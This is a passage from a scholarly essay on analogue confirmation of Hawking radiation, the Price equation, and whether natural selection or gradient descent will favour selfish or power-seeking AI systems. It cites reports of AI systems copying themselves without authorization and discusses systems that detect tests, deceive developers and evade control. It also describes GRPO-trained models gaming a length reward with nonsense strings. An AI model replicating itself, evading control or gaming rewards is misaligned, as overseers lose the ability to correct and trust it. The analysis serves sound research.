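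If X is true, the probability of E is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If X is false, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The overall probability of E is the average of the two, 0.58. After the observation, the probability of X is therefore

0.5 × 0.74 / 0.58 ≈ 0.64

and the probability of M is

0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.66

The same observation raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.93. So an experiment that nearly settles the matter for the fluid changes the probability of the claim about black holes by less than six percentage points. Better measurements of the same fluid would hardly help, because even certainty about A would bring the probabilities of X and M to only 0.67 each.

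The general formula shows why. The gain in the probability of M is

P(X) × P(not X) / P(E) × (difference X makes to A) × (difference A makes to E) × (difference X makes to M)

which here is 0.25/0.58 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.055. The links multiply, so a weak one anywhere makes the whole gain small, and a missing one makes it zero.

Experiments on analogues of different kinds do better than repetitions. A second water tank tells physicists more about water tanks. An optical fibre or a condensate has different short-wavelength physics, so a success there is a fresh test of X. With the same illustrative numbers, and assuming that experiments go wrong independently of one another, the probability of M develops like this:

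| Successful experiments | All on one kind of analogue | Each on a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column levels off at 0.80 because that is the probability of M when X is certain. The remaining doubt about black holes has nothing to do with short wavelengths, so fluid experiments cannot remove it. For the values that Dardashti and colleagues plot, three or four different analogues are enough to come close to the ceiling if the probability of X starts above 0.5.

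They also conclude that, other things being equal, physicists learn more from media they understand less, because a success that everyone expected is little evidence for X. Nappo and Cangiotti "emphatically" reject this advice, arguing that nobody could have recognized the signal in the electron experiment as an analogue of Hawking radiation without knowing the system in detail. An unfamiliar medium makes A less certain beforehand, which leaves more to learn, but it also makes E a less reliable sign of A. Other things are therefore seldom equal, and the advice is probably not much use to someone choosing a medium.

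### The objection that the link is assumed

Crowther and colleagues deny that any of this confirms anything about black holes. Their objection concerns M, because nobody knows whether Hawking's framework, quantum field theory on a curved background, describes actual black holes, and Hawking radiation was supposed to be one of the few ways to test it. A pendulum and an electrical circuit also share an equation, but physicists can measure both and check that each obeys it. In the black hole case, they can check only the fluid. An experiment on a fluid can therefore support the claim that *anything the framework describes* will radiate, which is different from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault (2021), in *Analogue Quantum Simulation*, draw a related distinction between experiments meant to reveal the properties of a mathematical model and those meant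 to reveal something about a concrete physical system.

They think the Bayesian version has the same problem, because whoever draws the link between X and M has already assumed that black holes belong in the same class as the fluids. They compare it to a dispute about minds. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that any system with the right functional organization is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. If observing conscious humans counts as confirmation, both should become more confident with every human they meet that the population of China, taken as a single system, is conscious. The dualist will reply that looking at humans doesn't address the question.

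Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, answer that this standard would rule out all inductive reasoning. Every inductive argument has to start by giving its hypothesis some probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Drawing conclusions about places that nobody can reach is not unusual either. Physicists accepted a theory of the nuclear reactions in the sun's core based on experiments on Earth and observations of starlight, though no light reaches us directly from the core. Inference from one kind of system to another can also build up a track record, because physicists can find an effect in one medium, predict it in a second, and then check whether it occurs there.

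This answers the charge of circularity, at least in its strict form, because giving a hypothesis some chance of being true is not the same as assuming it. But the sun is an awkward precedent, because on Evans and Thébault's own account, the detection of neutrinos from its core is what finally established the theory. The first counts disagreed with the prediction, and the two matched only after physicists discovered that neutrinos change type in flight. Observations of the sun itself could therefore have contradicted the theory, and for a while they seemed to. No observation of a black hole has tested Hawking radiation in this way. Evans and Thébault call the difference one of degree.

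The reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. X combines the claim that short wavelengths don't matter in laboratory media with the claim that they don't matter in black holes, and the experiments test only the first. If the two claims are independent, the network reduces to the unconnected one, and M stays at 0.60 however many fluids radiate. If there is an even chance that the laboratory result has no bearing on black holes, the first success raises M to about 0.63, and the ceiling on M falls from 0.80 to 0.70. So the value of the experiments depends on how good the reasons are for treating X as one claim, and more experiments on fluids can't supply those reasons. Evans and Thébault come close to this point when they grant that someone with low confidence in the universality arguments could not regard the conclusion about black holes as well supported, however many analogues succeed.

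### How good the universality argument is

Unruh and Schützhold show that short wavelengths don't matter if certain conditions hold. There must be a preferred frame of reference that falls freely into the hole, the very short waves must start in their lowest energy state as seen from that frame, and the waves' surroundings must change slowly enough, compared with the waves' own oscillation, for them to stay in that state. Whether black holes meet these conditions is an open empirical question, as Unruh and Schützhold say, and they describe exceptions that "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial". Crowther and colleagues add that a preferred frame would violate a basic symmetry of relativity at very short distances, and that experiments have made such a violation seem unlikely.

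Gryb and colleagues compare this argument, and two other families of arguments for Hawking radiation, with the best universality arguments in physics, which concern phase transitions. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, materials with very different constituents follow the same numerical laws. Physicists can explain this by using renormalization group methods to show that most of the microscopic detail drops out at larger scales. The same explanation covers changes of detail within one material and differences between materials, and physicists can test it on both sides of any comparison. The arguments for Hawking radiation lack this unity. Those that are more robust to unknown short-distance physics apply to fewer cases and are less physically realistic, while those that apply more widely are less robust.

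Some analogues have no universality argument to support them. For example, droplets bouncing on a vibrating bath of oil reproduce some of the behaviour of quantum particles. *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (2019) distinguishes analogue simulations, which a universality argument may support, from analogue "illustrations", for which it is much harder to see how one could argue for confirmation.

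### A more ordinary kind of support

Nappo and Cangiotti think these experiments provide some evidence but doubt that they have a special status. A conditional result can't justify the probability above 0.5 that Dardashti and colleagues propose for X unless there is also reason to believe the conditions hold. Without such a reason, Nappo and Cangiotti say, the experiments amount to a weak induction from a few imperfect substitutes. They would rather treat the case as an ordinary argument from analogy of the kind Hesse described, like an inference from mice to humans. Such arguments always assume some uniformity that nobody has proved. Galileo had no independent proof that light behaves on the moon as it does on Earth, but his observations still supported his conclusion that the moon has mountains.

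On this view, the argument from the fluid to the black hole depends on there being no critical difference between them, and Nappo and Cangiotti offer two reasons to think there is none. One is Unruh's remark that something might make the gravitational case behave differently, but "it is hard to imagine what that something could be". This is a weak reason, because we don't yet have a quantum theory of gravity. It resembles passing Bartha's test because we know too little about the target.

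The other, better reason is Unruh's 2011 result that the quantum noise from a linear amplifier depends only on how the amplifier acts on classical signals. A horizon is such an amplifier, so a water tank that tests only stimulated waves also bears on spontaneous quantum emission. This closes one gap between the water tanks and black holes but leaves the trans-Planckian gap open because, as Nappo and Cangiotti concede, quantum field theory may turn out to be too rough an approximation to the final theory of gravity. Nappo and Cangiotti therefore claim limited support for Hawking's prediction, short of proof, and Evans and Thébault likewise say that even a wide range of successful analogues would not put it beyond reasonable doubt.

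### What to ask of any transfer

None of the three groups thinks the shared equation is enough by itself to make fluid experiments evidence about black holes. Dardashti and colleagues rely on a universality argument, Nappo and Cangiotti rely on the absence of a critical difference, and Crowther and colleagues think neither is available for black holes. Applying a result from one system to another therefore requires support for the claim that the differences between them don't affect the result.

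In the argument from evolution to AI training, one such detail is reproduction. Evidence that selection produced mismatched desires in another species would be like repeating an experiment in the same water tank. It would strengthen the claim about selection, but more evidence of this kind would soon stop adding anything to the claim about training. The same result in a different kind of optimizer would count for more, if there were some reason to think that gradient descent belonged in the same group. Researchers can test today's networks directly, but they can't test systems that nobody has built yet, just as they can't experiment on a black hole.

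## The Price equation and natural selection among AI systems

Some results about selection apply to AI systems whether or not these systems resemble organisms. The most general is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of a trait changes in a population from one round to the next. It follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it holds for wolves, web browsers and language models. Treating AI systems as an instance of it therefore leaves almost no premises to check. The best-known argument that selection will make AI systems dangerous uses this equation, but it also depends on premises that are not true by definition.

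### Deriving the equation

Take a population of AI systems and a trait z that someone can measure, such as the share of tasks in which a system acts without asking permission. System i has the trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ copies in the next round, where a system that stays in service counts as a copy of itself. Copies may differ from the original, so let their average trait value be zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average, z̄′, is the total over all copies divided by their number:

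z̄′ = Σ wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Write E for an average over the present systems and w̄ for the average number of copies. Dividing top and bottom by the number of present systems gives

z̄′ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance of w and z is E(wz) − w̄z̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ from both sides therefore leaves

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance part is the selection term, which is positive when systems with a high trait value leave more copies than the rest. The other part, the transmission term, is the average change in the trait between a system and its copies, with more weight on systems that leave more copies.

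Suppose a company runs three variants with trait values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.5. Demand leads it to keep one copy of each of the two more cautious variants and two copies of the boldest, so the next round contains 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.575. In the Price equation, w̄ is 4/3, E(wz) is 2.3/3 and w̄z̄ is 2/3, so the covariance is 0.1. Dividing by w̄ gives 0.075, which is the whole change in the average.

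Now suppose the company retrains both copies of the boldest variant before release, lowering each to 0.65. The selection term is still 0.075, but the transmission term is 2 × (−0.15)/4, or −0.075, so the average stays at 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that such a population undergoes natural selection but doesn't evolve.

If the population is a single network in training, the covariance is zero and the transmission term is the entire change in the trait, so the equation only equates that change with itself.

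### What the equation leaves open

The equation describes a round that has already happened. To forecast the next round, we need to know how copying will depend on the trait in that round. If each bold system again leaves two copies and each cautious one leaves one, the average rises from 0.575 to 0.65. If an accident puts customers off bold systems, so that each bold system leaves one copy and each cautious one leaves two, the average falls back to 0.5, and the equation fits that result as exactly as it fits the first.

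A covariance also doesn't show why customers wanted the bold variant. It may have been cheaper, in which case a cheap and cautious competitor could reverse the trend. The Price equation also requires specifying which system each new one descends from. This is easy for copied weights and much harder for a network that a developer trains from scratch using a rival's published methods.

### Lewontin's conditions

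The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The selection term in the Price equation is zero if individuals don't vary or if they all leave the same number of offspring. If offspring don't resemble their parents, the transmission term can cancel the effect of selection.

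Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. They will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things and will adapt general models to their own needs. Heredity (he calls it retention) requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones, which happens when developers copy weights, reuse datasets and architectures, or train one system to imitate another. Success will differ because people adopt some systems more widely than others. His example from outside biology is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft shifted its focus to Edge, which now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

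These conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them does not guarantee that a trait will spread. The encyclopedia gives Okasha's reason. Suppose some bold models are popular, but customers retrain them so heavily that they lose their boldness, while other bold models pass the trait on faithfully but attract few customers. Bold models may then leave more copies on average, and descendants may resemble their ancestors on average, without boldness spreading. In his appendix, Hendrycks adopts a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that the trait help cause the difference in success and that it be transmitted without systematic bias.

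Several works of 2026 examine how these conditions apply to actual models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals. It proves that they form a Darwinian population under certain assumptions, for example that descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents. The proof matches each assumption to one of the conditions, so the open question is whether the assumptions hold in the AI industry. The paper also measures fitness by benchmark performance, whereas fitness in the Price equation is the number of copies. A model that leads every benchmark may have no descendants because it costs too much to build on.

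A market in which hundreds of firms fine-tune the same model has plenty of heritable variation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) appears to disagree, since it holds that such variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", but it is describing single, monolithic models, which can't generate variation by themselves.

The closest case to an organism is a model that reproduces itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator, though its tests used small models. The only real large language model among them was one of the smallest available, and it couldn't pass on its full competence within the budget. The paper also found that such evolution can stop, because a language model, unlike any organism, can set its own mutation rate to zero, after which its lineage copies itself perfectly. Selection can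 still act on the existing lineages, but once only one remains, the selection term is zero.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The Price equation counts Darwinian change in its selection term and Lamarckian change in its transmission term. The transmission term also includes the effect of a developer retraining a model between releases. This effect could easily be larger than the selection term, and its direction depends on what the developer trains for.

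### From selection to selfishness

Nothing so far implies that dangerous systems will spread. Hendrycks reaches that conclusion by adding two premises: that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps a system's own information propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

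His main reason is that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the less constrained agent should do better in a competitive market and spread. Similarly, a system that has become awkward to remove from daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. A system that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful.

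Hendrycks then considers whether the processes that made animals cooperative would protect people. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, and he expects humans to have little to offer far more capable systems. Group selection would favour groups made up only of AIs, unless humans added something to a mixed group. Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Hendrycks reverses this inequality, but his conclusion that kin selection would not protect people follows from the correct version, because the relatedness between humans and AIs is close to zero.

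Hendrycks's conclusion that selfish AI systems will spread depends heavily on his broad definition of selfishness. He counts a system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, or if it is so charming that its users would object to losing it. Under this definition, the spread of selfish systems is unsurprising and is little evidence of danger. He accepts that selfishness in his sense doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself. To conclude that power-seeking systems will spread, he needs to show that power-seeking covaries positively with copying over many rounds, and that retraining doesn't cancel this covariance.

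Hendrycks argues for that covariance in words but doesn't estimate it. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), noting that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models Hendrycks could have used. A model would at least have to include what a firm loses when its agent breaks the law and the authorities notice. If that loss is large enough, the more constrained agent leaves more copies.

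### Who chooses what to copy

The most common objection, which Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop in *The Selfish Machine*, is that people decide which systems to copy. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and becomes less so as intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which dog breeders can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that the danger could be grave if AI systems ever "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

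Hendrycks anticipated the objection and replies that competition constrains the choices of the people nominally in control. A developer who selects against selfish traits may end up with a less competitive product, while someone else builds the selfish one. Selecting against a trait is also difficult if a system can tell when it is being tested, and may come too late once a society depends on the system. He says that selecting an AI for competitiveness "is easily interpreted as natural selection".

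The Price equation doesn't distinguish selection by a breeder from selection by a predator, so Hendrycks can count every choice a customer makes as natural selection. But this weakens his argument, because natural selection could then dominate AI development and still favour obedient systems, as it did with dogs. His point about competition gives some reason to expect buyers to put performance ahead of safety. How far they do so is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between chatbots and weapons.

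The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw the same distinction in an April 2026 article, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans control reproduction, and in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds a reason to doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding dogs. Animal breeders selected traits that didn't affect whether humans could control the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control. The announcement also warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

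The antibiotic comparison applies only if AI systems already reproduce outside human control and differ heritably in how well they evade it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They say this ability did not evolve but makes the ecosystem scenario possible. They also point out that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

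Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also denies that a deployed language model can deceive in the biological sense, because its future propagation doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. This seems too strong. If a developer uses user ratings to help decide which models to keep, and users rate flattering falsehoods highly, then propagation does depend on deception, even though the developer controls every copy. Boudry is more plausible when he says that this is far from an evolved drive to survive, which he thinks would take very many rounds of selection. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

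Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the breeder–ecosystem distinction without measurable thresholds. The terms of the Price equation would be natural things to measure, for instance by recording which agents a company copies and how those agents had behaved in tests.

### A law that fits every learner

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, extends the equation from populations to learning algorithms. His law is

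Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for the parameters, which in biology are average trait values. The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and the metric M sets how far a given force moves them. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise with mean zero.

To get from the Price equation to the law, Frank first rescales fitness so that its average is 1. In the example of the three variants, the numbers of copies become 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. He then rewrites the covariance as a regression slope times a variance. The slope of rescaled fitness on the trait is 1.25 and the variance of the trait is 0.06, so the selection term is still 0.075. In the law, f is the slope, M is the variance, and the bias is the transmission term.

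A single network has no variance. Frank's answer is to let the population shrink around one point, where the regression slope becomes an ordinary gradient and some other quantity takes over as the metric. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight at 3, M is the step size of 0.1 and f is −6, so the weight moves by −0.6. Other learners fit as follows:

| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b |
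|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | covariance of the traits | slope of fitness on the traits | changes in transmission |
| Bayesian updating | variance under current beliefs | slope of relative likelihood on the parameter | none |
| Plain gradient descent | step size | downhill slope of the error | none |
| Newton's method | inverse curvature of the performance function | slope of performance | none |
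| Adam, a common way of training networks | a scale for each weight, from past slopes | slope of performance | momentum |

In stochastic gradient descent, the noise term covers the error that comes from estimating the slope on a sample.

Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" but a way of dividing change into parts, and that its value lies in unifying separate fields. It can help an algorithm designer to notice that two methods differ only in their metric. But no observation could contradict the law. If an engineer replaces a weight of 3 with 7 by hand, the law still holds, with the change of 4 counted as bias. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found the same weakness in expected utility theory.

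The equation makes predictions only when its terms are fixed in advance. If M is set to 0.1, f to the downhill slope, and the bias and noise to zero, it predicts that the weight will be 2.4 after one step. The prediction is specific to these settings, so it doesn't carry over to wolves.

Some statements fall in between. Suppose the bias and noise are zero, the force is the slope of a fixed performance function, and the metric is positive in every direction. Then a small enough step raises performance unless the slope is zero. This covers simple cases of both selection and gradient descent, and it could turn out to be false of a given learner. But it predicts only that performance will rise. Two networks can perform equally well with different dispositions, and the statement gives no reason to expect one set of dispositions over the other.

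The letter M can also mislead, because it stands for different things in the two processes. In natural selection, M comes from the population's own variation, so a trait that doesn't vary can't respond to selection, however useful a change would be. In gradient descent, M is the step size, which an engineer chooses, and a weight moves whenever its slope isn't zero. Both processes obey Frank's law, but a biologist would be wrong to infer that training can't change a feature that all current models share. Results that assume a more specific evolutionary process, such as the proof that mutation and selection become equivalent to gradient descent in a limit, apply to fewer systems but support more detailed conclusions about them.

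## Natural selection and gradient descent: how far the mathematics agrees

Frank's law covers both natural selection and gradient descent, but it yields no predictions about either until its terms are specified. A short proof yields a prediction by making much stronger assumptions. If a lineage mutates in tiny random steps, and fitter mutants are more likely to replace their parents, its average step points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. If low error counts as high fitness, that is also the direction of gradient descent. Some writers on AI safety cite the proof as a reason to apply lessons from evolution to AI training.

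### A parent and a mutant

The proof represents a genome as a list of numbers, x, with fitness f(x). A parent has two offspring: an exact copy and a mutant, x + m. The mutation m comes from a radially symmetric distribution, so a mutation of a given size is equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two offspring is selected as the next parent, and a larger fitness advantage never lowers the mutant's chance of being selected. If the copy is selected, the genome is unchanged and the process repeats, so a "step" is the first mutant selected.

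For a tiny mutation, the mutant's fitness advantage is approximately

f(x + m) − f(x) ≈ length of m × steepness of f × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the mutation and the uphill direction. The cosine is 1 for a mutation straight uphill, 0 for one sideways and −1 for one straight downhill. Among mutations of the same size, the chance of winning therefore depends only on the angle.

By symmetry, the average step points uphill. For every mutation that leans to the left of uphill, there is an equally likely one that leans just as far to the right. Both have the same chance of taking over the population, so their sideways parts cancel. Every uphill mutation also has a downhill mirror image, which is just as likely to arise but less likely to take over, so the uphill steps outweigh the downhill ones.

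Suppose that uphill is north and, for simplicity, that each mutation is equally likely to go 0.01 north, south, east or west. A northward mutant wins with probability 0.6, an eastward or westward one with 0.5 and a southward one with 0.4. Of the mutants that win, 30 percent went north, 20 percent south and 25 percent each east and west. Their average step is (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.01, or 0.001 to the north, although 70 percent of them went in other directions.

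### Six assumptions

| Assumption | What real evolution does | What changes without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | Fitness depends on the environment and on other organisms, and both change | The uphill direction keeps moving, and populations can cycle or settle into stable mixtures of types |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA is a string of four letters, and its length can change | There is no exact gradient, only differences in fitness between neighbouring genomes |
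| Mutation favours no direction | Some mutations arise more often than others | The average step leans towards the directions that vary most |
| Mutations are infinitely small | Mutations are mostly small but always finite | The match is only approximate, and the curvature of the fitness function starts to matter |
| Only one or two individuals exist at a time | Many mutants compete at once | The proof still works if each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises |
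| Each individual inherits from one parent | Many species reproduce sexually, and bacteria exchange genes | The proof needs a different form, which assumes that genes mix throughout the population |

The result holds up better when the last two assumptions are dropped together than when the fifth is dropped alone. In a large population without sex, several mutants compete as whole genomes, a case the proof doesn't cover. Sex mixes genes, so each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness. The genome that the population shares then moves by the sum of the mutations that spread, and since each of those points uphill on average, so does the sum. This version still needs a fixed fitness function, and it also needs mutations so small that they don't alter one another's effects and a population that never splits into separate species.

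Frank's law already allows for mutation that favours some directions, because under natural selection it multiplies the slope of fitness by the covariance of the traits. For traits that follow a bell curve, *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) applies a rule of the same form to organisms and to a family of algorithms called evolution strategies. Suppose two uncorrelated traits have variances of 4 and 1, and fitness rises equally fast with each. Fitness still increases as the population evolves, but the population moves along (4, 1), about 31 degrees away from the steepest direction, (1, 1).

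The assumption of a fixed fitness function probably matters most for comparisons with AI. A network trained on a fixed dataset has a fixed error function, but organisms that compete with one another don't have a fixed fitness function. They are more like a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself.

### What the average leaves out

The randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from sampling the training data, whereas the randomness in the proof comes from mutation. A small example shows that this difference can matter for the claim that the two processes are equivalent.

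Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its error on a training example is g(x + 2y), where g is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. The gradient on one example is (g, 2g). The average gradient is (0, 0), so the average error is flat everywhere. With a step size of 0.1 and one example at a time, SGD moves the weights by either (−0.1, −0.2) or (0.1, 0.2). After 100 steps, x is typically about 1 from its starting point and y about 2, but the pair is still on the same line. Averaging over larger batches shortens the steps but keeps the weights on that line.

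Average fitness is flat here, so selection on it favors no mutant over another. A mutant with x up and y down is as likely to be selected as one with both up, so the two weights move independently and the lineage wanders over the whole plane. The average step is zero under both processes, as the proof requires. But mutation moves in the direction (2, −1) as readily as in any other, while SGD never does, because moving that way doesn't change the loss on any training example.

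Variation in natural environments could play the part of the data, but it would make the two weights correlated only if the same conditions lasted for many generations. Suppose that each generation lives through one of two kinds of year, corresponding to the two values of g. A mutant that moves along the line might win with probability 0.6 in one kind of year and 0.4 in the other. If the years come at random, its average chance is 0.5, the same as for a mutant that moves off the line. If one kind of year lasts for many generations, the lineage drifts a long way along the line before conditions reverse, though mutation keeps adding movement off the line.

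The proof may also show little about natural selection in particular. The gradient is the only direction its set-up singles out, so almost any method that compares nearby fitness values without a built-in bias would pass the same test. A defender can accept this and say that selection belongs to a broad family of noisy gradient methods, whose differences don't affect conclusions about AI. Whether that is right depends on the conclusion. Plain SGD and Adam use the same gradients, but engineers choose carefully between them because they learn at different speeds and can end at networks with different properties.

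The shared part of the mathematics does imply that if a change lowers fitness now, neither process favours it on account of a larger gain it would make possible later. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* includes a related theorem: under certain conditions, a population that starts near one peak and varies little can't leave it, even if a higher peak exists. Larger mutations can cross the valley between peaks, so this conclusion also weakens away from the limit.

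### Testing the limit on small networks

The proof gives the direction of the average step but leaves its length open. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived both for a specific selection rule. Their algorithm adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of a single network. It keeps the change if the error doesn't rise, and otherwise keeps it with probability

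e^(−β × increase in error)

where β sets how strict selection is. For any finite β, as σ shrinks, the average change in the weights becomes

−(βσ²/2) × gradient of the error

which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, so that the algorithm rejects every change for the worse, the average step has a length of about 0.4σ however steep the slope is. So the strictness of selection determines whether a steep slope produces a larger step than a gentle one.

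In both cases, the result is gradient descent plus white noise, which is independent across weights and over time. This differs from SGD, whose noise depends on the data, so the derivation doesn't resolve the objection about the two weights. The noise is also very large compared with the downhill movement. In a network with a million weights, a mutation is about 1,000σ long, but under the strictest rule an accepted mutation moves only about 0.8σ downhill on average.

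Since real mutations are finite, Whitelam and colleagues also ran simulations. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine curve, once by gradient descent and many times by mutation under the strictest rule. Single evolutionary runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs approximated it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a deeper network with 7,489 weights, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. At a finite β, single runs did not closely resemble gradient descent, but their average did. With larger mutations, the networks could still learn but followed a different path from gradient descent, and with very large mutations they could not learn in any reasonable time.

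These averages are weak evidence about any single run of evolution or training. Human evolution happened once, and a laboratory usually releases a model from one training run.

A later paper, *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026), extends the result to competition among offspring. It studies the (1+M) genetic algorithm, in which a parent produces M mutants and the best of them replaces it, unless the parent is better than all of them. For small mutations, this is normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that only its direction matters, with added noise. The noise is anisotropic, meaning that its strength along the gradient differs from its strength across it. The speed of descent grows slowly with the number of mutants per generation. With 100 mutants, the algorithm descends about six times as fast per generation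 as with one, but needs 100 times as many evaluations.

The paper also addresses an old objection, that random mutation must be hopeless in a space with billions of dimensions because almost every mutation points the wrong way. Whitelam estimates how much slower the algorithm with one mutant is than gradient descent:

slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

The curvatures measure how sharply the error bends in each direction. If 1,000 directions all bend equally, the slowdown is about 6,300, and it grows in proportion to the number of weights. But neural networks have a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones. If the k-th largest curvature is proportional to 1/k^1.3, which is at the steep end of what researchers have measured in networks, the slowdown never exceeds about 25, however many weights there are. At the shallow end, the slowdown still grows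 with the number of weights, but much less than proportionally. Whitelam calls this a plausible scaling argument, since it assumes a simple bowl-shaped error function that real networks need not have.

### Language models trained without gradients

Engineers have now run a related method on full-sized language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights, which means that they took trained models and trained them further on a particular task. At each iteration, their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then applies the rule

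new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of (score × noise)

where the program first rescales the scores so that their average is zero. Noise that led to a good score pulls the weights towards it, and noise that led to a bad score pushes them away. No copy survives into the next round, so this evolution strategy (ES) is less like natural selection than Whitelam's algorithms are. With a very large number of copies, its update would follow a gradient: that of the reward averaged over a cloud of nearby networks.

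The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, and gradient descent makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. ES did better on all seven models they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison and found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks. Two models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown, in percent:

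| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The two teams' GRPO figures differ much more than their ES figures, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how well each team set up GRPO. Neither study settles which method is more accurate.

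Safety depends on more than accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer concisely, rewarding it only for how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model. When this penalty was weak or absent, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned a good reward without answering the question. Models trained with ES reached a similar reward without the penalty and didn't produce such strings.

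Their explanation is that ES scores a group of networks with similar weights, so a trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights would score badly across the group. They say that direct evidence for this is still missing. The comparison covers one task, with four runs per setting, and the two methods differ in more than the use of gradients, since GRPO randomizes the choice of words and ES randomizes the weights. Still, the two methods reached similar scores, and only one of them exploited a flaw in the reward.

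### Wandering and forgetting

The follow-ups found a second difference, in how well the model keeps its existing abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Under ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 percent below its best value. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. ES also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

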